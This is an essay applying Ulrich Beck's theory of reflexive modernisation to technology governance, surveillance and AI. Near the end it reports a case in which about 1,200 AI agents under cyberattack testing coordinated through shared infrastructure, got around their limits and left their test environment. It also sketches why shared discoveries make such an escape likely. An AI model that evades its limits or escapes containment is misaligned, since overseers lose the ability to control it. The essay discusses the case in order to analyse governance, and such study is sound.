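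Beck eventually gave up the idea of a single break between first and second modernity. In *Vergangenheit und Zukunft der Moderne*, Beck and Mulsow (2014) admit that the theory had used first modernity mainly as a negative foil, a "Pappkamerad" (cardboard dummy). They also take up Münch's complaint that the theory described only recent German society. They propose several thresholds, which differ between countries and between subjects such as population, the economy and ideas.

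On these terms, one can still say that the law on new technologies changed. In 1802 Herz, a doctor, proposed introducing vaccination through a small trial, a pause to observe and a larger trial, but governments ignored his plan. In 1990 the European Community prescribed a similar procedure for genetically modified organisms.

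## Reflexive governance: turning the diagnosis into technology policy

Beck described a change that nobody had planned. In the 2000s, researchers studying energy, farming and new technologies asked whether governments could plan for such changes. They called their programme reflexive governance, meaning that governments try to take account of the side effects of their own policies and revise them accordingly. Feindt and Weiland (2018), who introduced a journal issue on *Reflexive governance*, trace its appeal to disappointment that decades of environmental regulation, market incentives and consultation had not brought a lasting fall in pollution. As a result, scholars began to suspect the institutions that had made the policies.

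Much of the field builds on *Reflexive Governance for Sustainable Development* (2006), a book edited by Jan-Peter Voß, Dierk Bauknecht and René Kemp that includes a chapter by Beck.

### Two orders of reflexivity

In the closing chapter, *Reflexive governance*, the three editors write that governments spend much of their effort repairing the unintended results of earlier policies. They call this first-order reflexivity, and it is Beck's self-confrontation applied to governing. They call it second-order reflexivity when people recognise this condition and deliberately change how they handle problems.

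Suppose a housing ministry pays landlords to seal draughty flats. The flats use a third less gas, as intended. But the draughts had also carried off the damp from cooking and washing, and mould begins to grow. The mould is first-order reflexivity, even if nobody has linked it to the sealing. Second-order reflexivity begins when officials ask why the programme measured only gas use and so overlooked damp. They might then seal the flats in a few streets, measure the humidity and talk to tenants before sealing the rest.

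Second-order reflexivity is reflection in Beck's terms, but Voß and colleagues set a stricter condition for it than Beck does for reflection. A ministry that pays to clean up the mould but goes on sealing flats has noticed the effect, so Beck would say that it has begun to reflect. Voß and colleagues would still call this first-order reflexivity, because the ministry repairs the damage without examining how it governs.

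They recommend experiments, thinking early about long-term effects, research that includes practical knowledge, and shared decisions on goals and measures. They decline to define success by results such as meeting an emissions target, since people may learn that the target was wrong. Instead, they would judge the process, for example by whether different views get an equal hearing, and look for signs that institutions are changing. This makes the programme hard to test, because a ministry that consulted everybody and revised its procedures would score well even if the tenants still had mould.

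### Stirling's three terms

In *Precaution, Foresight and Sustainability*, his chapter in the same book, Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, distinguishes three ways officials think: unreflectiveness, reflection and reflexivity. Unreflective officials attend only to the most obvious features of a problem. Reflective officials consider the full range of features that seem relevant. Reflexive officials also recognise that their view of the problem depends on their own position, and that forming that view can change their position.

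| | What the ministry examines | What it reports to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Unreflective | Gas use | Seal every flat |
| Reflective | Gas use, damp, health, rents and costs | Seal every flat and fit ventilation |
| Reflexive | All of these, and its own reasons for treating draughts as the problem | Which plan makes sense to tenants, landlords or energy companies, and what each of them assumes |

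After ten years of insulation subsidies, the ministry will employ insulation specialists and hear regularly from insulation firms, so its next study will probably take insulation as its starting point too. Reflexivity in Stirling's sense includes noticing this effect of past policy.

Stirling's vocabulary is almost the reverse of Beck's. For Beck, mould that nobody has noticed is reflexivity, whereas Stirling reserves the word for a deliberate effort. What Stirling calls reflection and reflexivity are both kinds of reflection in Beck's sense. Voß and colleagues found Stirling's usage fruitful but thought it left out the repair work that takes up so much of modern government, and they proposed the two orders partly to prevent confusion. Feindt and Weiland nevertheless credit the two orders to Stirling.

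In *Moving inside or outside?* (Smith and Stirling, 2006), Stirling and his colleague Adrian Smith define the difference between reflection and reflexivity in a way that can be checked. They call an assessment reflective if it takes in a wide range of evidence and views, and reflexive if its results open up a choice by showing which option looks best under which assumptions, instead of closing it down with a single recommendation.

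Smith and Stirling argue that a wider range of views need not produce one best plan, and a simple vote shows why. Tenants rank rent support first, insulation second and heat pumps third. The energy ministry ranks insulation first, heat pumps second and rent support third. The electricity company ranks heat pumps first, rent support second and insulation third. With one vote each, insulation beats heat pumps, heat pumps beat rent support, and rent support beats insulation, all by two to one. Asking more people would not necessarily break this circle. An expert who reports a single winner has chosen a method that breaks it, and they want that choice made openly.

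### What official reflection can leave out

Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, had already called for something like Stirling's reflexivity. In *Public uptake of science*, Wynne (1993) uses "reflexivity" to mean a systematic exploration of the commitments that frame knowledge before anyone collects data. Almost ten years later, he argued that official concern with risk can hinder this exploration.

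Wynne (2002), in *Risk and Environment as Legitimatory Discourses of Technology*, grants that environmental criticism has been one of the most effective checks on new technologies. But when a public inquiry asks whether an insulating foam gives off dangerous fumes, everybody, including the critics, tends to accept that scientists can predict the foam's effects, or will soon be able to. Nobody has to explain why the government funded research on this foam and not on something else. Wynne argues that more open and accountable risk assessment even draws attention away from that earlier decision, and so helps to legitimise whatever the most powerful innovators were already doing.

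This is a sharp criticism of Beck's hope that conflicts over hazards would open technology to democratic debate. It is too sweeping if it means that arguments about risk never change the direction of technology, because they helped to end the production of CFCs. But it explains why a government can hold many hearings on risk and still never discuss what a technology is for. The special treatment of weedkiller-tolerant plants in the EU's new law on gene editing is an exception.

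### How much to open up

Every additional view makes agreement harder. Suppose each participant in a consultation has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a plan, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 35 per cent with ten participants and only 12 per cent with twenty. Voß and colleagues call the underlying problem the efficacy paradox. People in a complex situation must consider many aspects and stay flexible if they are to act well, but they cannot act at all without leaving most aspects out and committing themselves.

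They do not think anyone can resolve the paradox. Officials who never open a decision to discussion solve problems "with blinkers", and those who never settle one lose the ability to act. A government can instead open the discussion for a time and then settle on one strategy, or run several strategies side by side and compare their side effects. Running several costs more, but if one turns out badly, the others remain.

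In another chapter, Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, writes about the ironies of such steering. People who try to steer a technology also help to shape it, and what they can do depends on what others do. Their sense of control helps them to act, though the kind of control modern planners had in mind is an illusion, as Latour also thought. The housing ministry would soon face this problem, because landlords are unlikely to invest in a scheme if the minister announces that it is probably wrong in some way nobody has discovered.

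### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge explained why attempts to steer technology so often come at the wrong time. Early on, people can change a technology easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling remark in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite this dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

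Suppose builders fit a new kind of pipe seal in 1,000 homes, and the number of homes with the seal doubles every year. Each seal fails after eight years, and replacing it costs €2,000. In the first year, the builders could replace all the seals for €2 million, but they have no reason to. The first leaks appear in the ninth year, when 256,000 homes have the seal and replacing every seal would cost €512 million. By then the factories have stopped making the older kind.

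Beck's distinction separates two difficulties in this story. For eight years nobody knows that the homes are heading for trouble, which is reflexivity without reflection. More reflection might help if somebody suspected that the seal would age badly, because engineers could then test it under heat, but it would not help if the seal failed for a reason nobody had thought of. In the ninth year everybody knows about the leaks, and the bill is still €512 million. Beck wrote that reflexivity does not guarantee reflection, and Collingridge's late stage shows that even when people do reflect, change may not follow.

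Collingridge put little faith in prediction. He advised people to choose technologies they can correct cheaply and to keep alternatives available. If the number of homes with the seal had grown by half each year instead of doubling, about 25,600 would have had it in the ninth year, and replacement would have cost a tenth as much. But if the seal is good, some 230,000 households have to wait for it. Collingridge distrusted large units, long construction times, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, and he applied these criteria to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

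He also distrusted fields dominated by a few experts. His example was Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead from the 1930s, whose research led officials to adopt a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe worked for the lead industry, which by then had already won the dispute over leaded petrol.

Collingridge's dilemma became the standard starting point for responsible innovation, which research funders took up after 2010. Its advocates want researchers to anticipate effects, reflect on their own purposes, involve the public and respond to what they learn. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) adopted a version in 2013, and the EU made it a theme of its research programme for 2014–2020. According to Genus and Stirling, EU policy nonetheless treated innovation as good in itself and focused more on developing a chosen technology responsibly than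 on choosing among technologies. They also say the literature takes from Beck the idea that scientists will become more reflexive as risks become harder to calculate, though in Beck's own terms this would be reflection.

### A balloon over Norfolk

EPSRC tried the approach on a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). The scientists, led by Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, were studying whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, as those from large volcanic eruptions do. They planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk in October 2011 and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to it. The water could not affect the climate. The engineers wanted to know how a tethered balloon behaves, because a real system would need one at about 20 kilometres.

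The funders would release the money for the flight only after an independent panel had reviewed the plans. The panel, which met in June 2011, included natural scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group. Under its five criteria, the scientists had to show that the trial was safe and legal, explain its purpose clearly, describe the possible uses and effects of the technology, and find out what the public and interested groups thought.

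The panel was satisfied on safety and legality but asked for more work on the other three. In September the funders postponed the flight by six months, while more than 50 campaign groups demanded that they cancel it. In May 2012 Watson called it off, citing the lack of rules for field trials in climate engineering and a patent application for similar technology that two people connected with the project had filed before it began. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

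An ordinary safety review would have approved releasing 150 litres of water. The panel asked what the balloon might lead to, so its review went beyond the risk assessment that Wynne criticised. The review's effect on the outcome is harder to judge, because Watson made the decision, under pressure from campaigners, and none of the five criteria mentioned patents. The best-known account of the case is by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who took part in the process. In public workshops held by Cardiff University researchers, almost all participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead as research, but very few were comfortable with spraying particles into the stratosphere.

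Later events were less encouraging. A Harvard team gave up a similar balloon project in 2024, after the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, had objected to a test flight in Sweden. A small American company, Make Sunsets, had already released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking anybody, and Mexico then announced a ban. In October 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop the technology. Private firms had gone ahead while careful public researchers had stopped. The firms might have done so even if the researchers had continued, but a review can only restrain people who submit to it. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency returned to outdoor experiments as part of a £57 million programme, on condition that researchers publish an environmental assessment and consult local people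 first.

### Laboratories and ministries

SPICE tested reflection just before a field trial, whereas the American researcher Erik Fisher wanted to build it into daily laboratory work. He spent 33 months in a university engineering laboratory, asking the researchers as they worked what they were deciding, what else they could do and what might follow. He then organised a larger project in which doctoral students did the same for about twelve weeks in each of two laboratories, usually in different countries.

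Researchers typically began by saying they made no decisions and eventually acknowledged making many. Fisher found signs that the conversations made researchers more alert to social consequences without harming their work. Daan Schuurbiers, who visited one laboratory in the Netherlands and one in the United States, distinguished learning to pursue an aim better, for example with less waste, from questioning the aim itself.

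The evidence is modest. The visitors usually judged their own influence, and both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without one. A doctoral student in chemistry can choose a safer solvent but cannot change the earlier decision that Wynne points to, because funders and professors decide what the laboratory works on.

In 2001 the Dutch government adopted transition management, a method that Kemp had helped to develop, and brought companies, officials, researchers and campaigners together to plan a sustainable energy system and pay for experiments. Smith and the political scientist Florian Kern studied the policy through documents and interviews and concluded that established energy companies had too much influence over it. The head of Shell in the Netherlands chaired the task force meant to guide the transition. In 2010 renewable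 sources supplied about 4 per cent of the energy the Dutch used, one of the lowest shares in the EU, and a new government soon dropped the approach. Its designers had expected a transition to take a generation, so nine years was a short trial, but the companies' influence was a problem from early on.

Voß and colleagues warned that interest groups might misuse reflexive governance. They proposed fair procedures as the remedy, but these are difficult to guarantee when the government needs the cooperation of the largest companies taking part.

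### Planning for what nobody has foreseen

All of these schemes face an objection, because Beck defines reflexivity by effects that go unnoticed, and officials can plan only for side effects that somebody has thought of. Planned reflexivity would then extend the old belief in control to side effects, and it would have unnoticed side effects of its own.

Collingridge offers the best reply. A government can keep its mistakes small and reversible without foreseeing any particular harm. It only has to expect that some mistakes will occur, and past experience justifies that expectation. Slower growth made the faulty seals cheaper to replace, although nobody had predicted the leaks.

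Voß and colleagues add that people can learn from one another without meaning to. When opponents argue in public, neither side can safely ignore a good point, so each adjusts its plans even if it only wants to win. The editors write that this happens "behind actors' backs", and Rip made a similar point about controversies over technology in 1986. In Beck's terms, this learning is a beneficial side effect of the dispute. The editors accept that their strategies can make unwelcome surprises less likely but cannot rule them out.

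These replies work for harms that a small trial can reveal, but they are much weaker for harms that appear only when a technology is widespread. A city that tries out air conditioners in 50 flats will find cooler bedrooms and no warmer street, and more trials of this size would not reveal the problem. No field test of the first cars would have shown harm from their carbon dioxide. Delayed harms are also hard to catch, since a cautious builder who watched the new seal for five years would have seen nothing wrong. So a government can plan for unforeseen effects that show up early, locally and in a form that somebody is measuring, but Beck's most important examples mostly do not.

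### Knowing and carrying on

Reflexive governance also assumes that people who understand a side effect will want to do something about it, but some do not. Boström, Lidskog and Uggla (2016), in *A reflexive look at reflexivity in environmental sociology*, discuss "anti-reflexivity", a term the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap applied to the American conservative movement and its campaign against environmental science. Boström and his colleagues doubt that the term fits, because people who set out to discredit scientists have to think hard about how others will react. In Stirling's sense, they may be very reflexive.

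The political sociologist Ingolfur Blühdorn has a less comfortable explanation that does not depend on a group of opponents. In his view, the citizens of rich democracies know that their way of life is unsustainable but defend it because their idea of freedom depends on it. They want to travel, consume and reinvent themselves, and they see ecological limits as an attack on rights that earlier movements won for them. Governments respond with targets, summits and consultations that express concern but leave this way of life unchanged. His book *Unhaltbarkeit* ("Untenability", 2024) borrows Beck's subtitle, "On the way to another modernity", though Braun and Kluzik note in Soziopolis that he means a different modernity.

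If Blühdorn is right, reflexive governance could be part of the problem, because a well-run consultation lets people feel that they are dealing with a side effect when they have no intention of giving up what causes it. His argument also undermines a hope that Beck shared with his critics, that a society will change course once it sees what it is doing.

Recent policy gives him some support. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt about four fifths of the companies concerned from a duty to report on their environmental and social effects, and in December the European Parliament approved an even narrower duty. The EU's current research programme no longer has a separate section for science and society. Also in 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency moved to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. None of these decisions followed from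 a discovery that the side effects were smaller than previously thought. The Commission's reason was the cost to business. But that is a trade-off, and voters can prefer lower costs without deceiving themselves about the climate.

Solar power fits Blühdorn's view less well. Panels became cheap partly because governments that took warnings about carbon dioxide seriously had paid for them when they were expensive. Germany, for example, passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed a price for solar electricity. Chinese factories then expanded to meet the demand, which the German legislators had not planned. Once panels were cheap, many households that had ignored decades of warnings put them on their roofs. Blühdorn could say that these households were only protecting their way of life at a lower price, but that would not explain why governments had acted earlier.

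## Digital surveillance and artificial intelligence

Blühdorn describes citizens who know about a harm and carry on, but late in his life Beck turned to a harm that he thought citizens would normally never notice. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about the agency's secret programmes. Under one, called Prism, it obtained emails, photographs and other data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. That summer Beck wrote an essay on what he called the digital freedom risk.

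### A harm that does not hurt

In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, Beck grouped mass surveillance with nuclear energy, climate change and financial crises as a side effect of successful modernisation. It differed from them in how the public learned of it. Reactor failures at Chernobyl and Fukushima started public debates about nuclear power. The digital equivalent would be complete control of information across the world, and whoever had that control could also conceal it. Beck concluded that this catastrophe would normally go unnoticed, and that people knew of the danger only because one insider had spoken.

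The victims of surveillance also feel nothing, because losing privacy does not make them ill, flood their homes or lose them their jobs. The Cumbrian farmers could not sense caesium either, but instruments found it in their lambs, and the ban cost them money. An agency that copies an email leaves the original in place. Beck (2014) called digital risk "completely decoupled from our self-perception" in *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck*, an interview for the London School of Economics blog EUROPP. He said people might be under global surveillance and recognise it only when it was too late.

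Beck took some hope from the leak, because a single employee had turned the agency's technology against it, and no earlier empire had been so vulnerable to one person. But he thought public awareness would stay fragile, because he could not find a powerful group with an interest in keeping the issue in public view. Governments ran the surveillance together with the companies, so he did not think they could be trusted to control it. Users had come to treat their devices almost as sense organs, and the young in particular seemed unafraid. Terrorism also usually drew more attention than surveillance.

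### Side effect or secret programme?

Prism was not reflexivity by Beck's 1993 definition, because NSA officials planned it, knew what it did and kept it secret. In the interview, Beck himself described a deliberate choice, saying that NSA representatives had told Congress that searching a haystack for a needle was not very effective, so they had decided to take the whole haystack. Prism does fit one of his kinds of non-knowledge, the knowledge that people pass on selectively.

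The side effect arises earlier, when a phone company records who called whom, and when, in order to send out bills. The same records can be used to map friendships. The first of Snowden's documents to appear in the press showed that the NSA was collecting call records in bulk, and its analysts could follow them three steps out from a suspect. If everybody phones 40 people and no two lists overlap, the analysts reach 40 people, then 1,600, then 64,000. That is more than 65,000 people in total, nearly all of whom have done nothing but use a telephone.

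Companies and their customers, seeking convenience, had unintentionally built the means of surveillance without any public decision. This was reflexivity in Beck's sense, whereas the agency's later use of the records was policy.

Beck's claim that surveillance does not hurt also needs a qualification, because some of the loss of freedom he feared begins only when people become aware of the surveillance. After Snowden's disclosures, readers looked up Wikipedia articles on terrorism less often, apparently because they feared being watched. Secret surveillance can do other damage, for instance when an official wrongly bars a traveller from flying and the traveller never learns why.

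### Institutions that fail while they work

Beck wrote that the European courts, data protection officers and parliaments meant to defend basic rights "fail, even if they work", because their powers end at a border that data crosses freely. Article 10 of Germany's constitution, for example, declares the privacy of letters and telecommunications inviolable, but a German judge cannot enforce it against the US National Security Agency.

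Beck returned to this paradox in *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016), which he left unfinished. The ninth chapter is titled "Digital risk: Failing of functioning institutions", according to the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller NHBS. In her 2017 review of the book for BSLS, Gemma Curto explains that Beck used Prism to show that no nation could guarantee its citizens that their personal data belonged to them alone.

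Beck used "metamorphosis" to mean a change so deep that people's existing concepts no longer fit it, as a caterpillar cannot imagine the butterfly. Mythen's review article *The Metamorphosis of the World*, which shares its title with Beck's book, quotes Beck as saying it arrives "through the back door of side effects". In 1986 Beck had described industrial society as leaving by the back stairs, so his idea of unplanned change had survived thirty years of revision. But he now emphasised that bad events could have good side effects, and he gave Snowden's disclosures as an example because they had raised legal questions that nobody had pressed before.

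Mythen finds this too hopeful. Using climate change as a test case, Mythen argues that states give priority to economic growth, that companies defend the sources of their profits, and that people short of time and money cannot campaign for long. The objection applies even more strongly to surveillance, because the state benefits directly from the practice it would have to stop.

Events since 2013 partly support each of them. In 2014 the US president limited the analysts to two steps, which cuts the number of people in the example above from 65,640 to 1,640, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of call records. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangements under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. The court has no power outside Europe, but its rulings changed what companies in California had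 to do because they wanted European customers. However, the European Commission negotiated a replacement each time, and Congress renewed the law behind Prism in 2018 and 2024.

Beck proposed a global human right to data protection and a duty for employees of digital companies to resist abuses, with a union to support whistleblowers. He dismissed encryption because it left individuals to deal with a global problem on their own. He was too pessimistic about this, since within a few years the makers of browsers and messaging services had turned encryption on by default for billions of people, most of whom did nothing and may not have noticed. Encryption does not stop a company from handing over data it holds, but it made tapping internet cables much less useful.

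### Faits accomplis

Curran (2017), in *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy*, applied Beck's theory to companies that innovate so quickly that they create social *faits accomplis*, or changes that are hard to undo by the time anyone votes on them. The three examples are how digital devices have changed time spent with others and alone, the threat that AI will increase unemployment and inequality, and the environmental damage from equipment that is always on and constantly needs upgrading.

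Banking shows how a *fait accompli* comes about. Most customers of a town's last bank branch switch to an app because it saves them a trip, so the branch loses money and closes. By the time the council discusses how people without a smartphone will bank, there is no branch left to defend. This is the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, and Curran's use of Beck adds the question of who decided. Customers chose an app and the bank cut a cost, but nobody decided that the town should have no bank.

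Curran's more recent work fits the idea of unseen effects less well. In an article that TechCentral republished in September 2025, Curran compares the digital economy with finance before the crash of 2008. Both are "tightly coupled", the American sociologist Charles Perrow's term for systems whose parts depend on one another so closely, and with so little in reserve, that one failure spreads. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which airlines had installed to protect themselves, led to thousands of cancelled flights and took television stations off the air. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows.

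One important difference from 2008, according to Curran, is that prosperity hid the warning signs before the crash, whereas the warning signs of a digital breakdown are in plain view. Curran adds that the processes raising the danger are still speeding up, and expects governments to do little before a major crisis. If Curran is right about the warning signs, the public already knows about the general danger but not specifics such as which hospitals, airports and power companies rely on the same supplier.

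### Beck's ideas in writing about AI

Writers on AI governance tend to borrow the phrase "risk society", or reach conclusions close to Beck's by other routes, without using his distinction between reflexivity and reflection. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, cites *Risk Society* to describe the conditions companies now work under, but takes the argument from research on organisations. The hypothesis is that more regulation of AI may leave organisations with less control over it. Rules lead a company to spread authority over many departments and to set up committees that look responsible but decide nothing. Meanwhile, the company buys its AI from outside suppliers whose systems it cannot inspect, and in the end nobody feels entitled to intervene.

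Suppose a bank's lending model begins to refuse 30 creditworthy applicants a day. Previously, one manager could switch it off in an afternoon. Now five departments must agree in turn, each taking two working days, so the bank turns away 300 people before it acts. Frimpong does not put it this way, but Beck's later list of changes allows for this mechanism, in which deliberate reflection produces an unintended effect.

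So far the hypothesis is only a proposal, which Frimpong offers as a guide for research. One of its propositions is that concentrated authority is a sign of control, which is doubtful. If any engineer at a bank can alter the lending model in an afternoon, the bank has very concentrated authority but very little control. And without the five departments, perhaps nobody would have compared the refusals with the applicants' finances and noticed the mistake.

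*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) examines laws such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for others, such as recruitment, and leaves most alone. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry argues that some AI technologies do not pose risks in the proper sense, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcome would be. Gill had made the same point about insurers and environmental harms. Fry adds that any ranking of risks reflects a view of whose interests matter, much as Beck said of his relations of definition.

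Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop high-risk systems must estimate the dangers of their intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The estimate therefore leaves out effects that nobody can foresee. But companies must keep revising the estimate, users must report serious incidents, and a substantial change to the system triggers a new assessment. These duties make some allowance for non-knowledge. EU lawmakers had already adopted a similar approach for genetically modified crops.

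### When the makers give the warning

Sik (2026), in a Hungarian essay on AI and the irrationality of modernity, notes that those who benefit most from a technology rarely warn of its worst consequences. Yet AI industry leaders talk of an irreversible catastrophe, possibly within months. Sik thinks this is a reason to take them seriously, then turns to less spectacular but more likely dangers, including mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and a flood of fabricated content that destroys any shared sense of what is true.

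In Beck's account, companies and ministries promise safety until critics or events refute them. The smelters of Freiberg hired a chemist to clear them, and the leaded petrol industry had its own scientist to defend its product, but AI companies employ researchers to look for dangers and publish what they find. Some of their warnings may serve as advertising, since they imply that the product is powerful, but that does not explain why scientists with nothing to sell gave similar warnings decades earlier. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

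Good made his remark more than half a century before intelligent machines caused any harm. As with genetic engineering, Beck's sequence therefore holds only if people had learned from unexpected harm caused by other technologies. Some evidence that they had is a statement signed by the leaders of the main AI companies in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

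Beck hoped that reflection would lead to restraint but never said that it would, so the technology's continued development does not refute him. It is less clear whether his idea of an unnoticed self-confrontation still applies to a technology that people discuss this much. It does if the effects they discuss differ from the effects that are building up.

Doctors at four Polish clinics found an effect of the second sort in 2025. The clinics had introduced an AI tool that is good at helping doctors to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the examinations they still carried out without it, the doctors found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the tool arrived. They may have lost practice, although other changes at the clinics could also explain the drop. The suspected harm came from a tool that worked, whereas public debate about AI in medicine had mostly been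 about machine errors.

Nobody could prove or refute the general claim that some unnoticed effect always exists, but a list like Sik's makes it testable. If researchers in 2036 find that the most serious harms of AI were all on the lists of 2026, people will have gone ahead despite knowing the risks, and Beck's idea of reflexivity will have explained little. If the worst harm is one that was not on the lists, like the decline in the doctors' skill, the idea will have been useful, and wider reflection would have been useful too.

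### Twelve hundred agents

In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Agents are programs built on an AI model that work through a task by themselves. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes how the agents found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. About 1,200 of them exchanged tens of thousands of messages, built on one another's discoveries and got around some of the limits set for them. They eventually left their closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

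Fortunato sees no need to assume that the agents had hostile intentions, since they were pursuing their tasks, and compares the episode with schools that teach to the test. Fortunato's main lesson is that regulators who focus on single models may miss what a group can do that no member could do alone. The EU's AI Act concentrates on single models, as bank regulators before 2008 concentrated on single banks.

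Agents that share their discoveries can be far more likely to leave a test environment than agents working separately. Suppose that leaving takes three discoveries, and that each agent has an independent 1 in 100 chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of making all three. Even among 1,200 agents working separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 830. If they share what they find, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and success is almost certain. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this risk, even though it would correctly find each agent harmless on its own.

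Fortunato argues from incentives and does not need Beck's distinction, but the case fits it in an unexpected way. A test for dangerous abilities is a very clear example of organised reflection. The testers knew that the agents might break into computers, and tested them for that reason, but they had not planned for the channel between the agents. Their reflection therefore had an unintended effect, which reverses Beck's sequence, as happened with the philosophers of science.

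Under Beck's stricter 1994 definition, however, one incident at one company may not count as reflexivity, because existing authorities might be able to deal with it. Fortunato's point about liability also fits other cases better than this one. Fortunato argues that lawyers look for an actor, an action and a harm, and lose track of these among thousands of interactions. Here a single company ran all 1,200 agents, so a court would have no trouble identifying the defendant. Organised irresponsibility would begin when the agents of a hundred companies, each within its rules, caused a harm together.

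### What insurers exclude

Beck's test of a new kind of hazard was whether anyone would insure it, and in the digital essay he again listed insurance among the failing protections. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion for the time being. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. But the German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's began to cover losses from chatbot errors.

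Gill pointed to unknown probabilities, but AI poses another difficulty even if the insurer knows every number. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing €1 million through a faulty AI system. Total losses average €10 million a year, so the insurer charges each company €1,000 plus costs. If the companies use different systems that fail independently, the insurer will face more than 20 losses in a year only about once in 600 years.

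Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of failing for everybody at once. The average annual loss is still €10 million, and the fair premium is still €1,000. But if the model fails, the insurer owes €10 billion, a thousand years' worth of premiums. Raising the premium, as van den Daele advises, would not help much, because the insurer needs the whole sum immediately.

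So the exclusions may show only that insurers fear many losses at once. They are similarly cautious about floods, because a flood damages many houses at the same time.

### Racing with open eyes

Much of what happens in AI can be explained without unseen effects. Suppose two developers each believe that releasing a model now, instead of after six more months of testing, creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. Each expects the other to release a model with the same weaknesses anyway, so waiting would lose it €500 million in sales and barely reduce the danger. Both therefore release, although each had worked out the danger in advance and would have preferred that both wait. More reflection would not change their decision, but a rule binding both of them would.

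Fortunato makes this argument about the industry, where companies that may sincerely want safe AI lose ground to competitors if they slow down. Governments that could impose the rule hesitate for the same reason, since they regard the companies as strategic assets against other countries. An accident would still be a side effect, because nobody wants it, but the developers would have known it was possible. Fressoz's Parisians, who knew that the gasholder might explode and found reasons to build it, resemble them more than Beck's unsuspecting moderns do. Some developers also openly acknowledge the risk and defend taking it, on the debatable grounds that the benefits justify it or that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one.

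The distinction is more useful for understanding the slow loss of control that Fortunato expects, in which each decision to hand a task to an agent is sensible, but together the decisions leave people formally in charge of things they no longer follow. Suppose an office uses an agent to process 100 invoices a day, and a clerk checks them all. One in 1,000 is wrong, so the clerk finds a mistake about every ten days. The agent does well, and the office doubles the agent's workload every year. After five years the agent processes 3,200 invoices a day. The clerk can still check only 100 and still finds a mistake about every ten days, but about three wrong invoices now go out daily.

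The effect stays unseen only until somebody thinks to multiply the clerk's results by 32. Checking every invoice again would take 31 more clerks, and the office had bought the agent to save their wages. If the manager does the multiplication and decides that three wrong invoices a day cost less than the clerks, the mistakes will continue as before, but as a deliberate choice.
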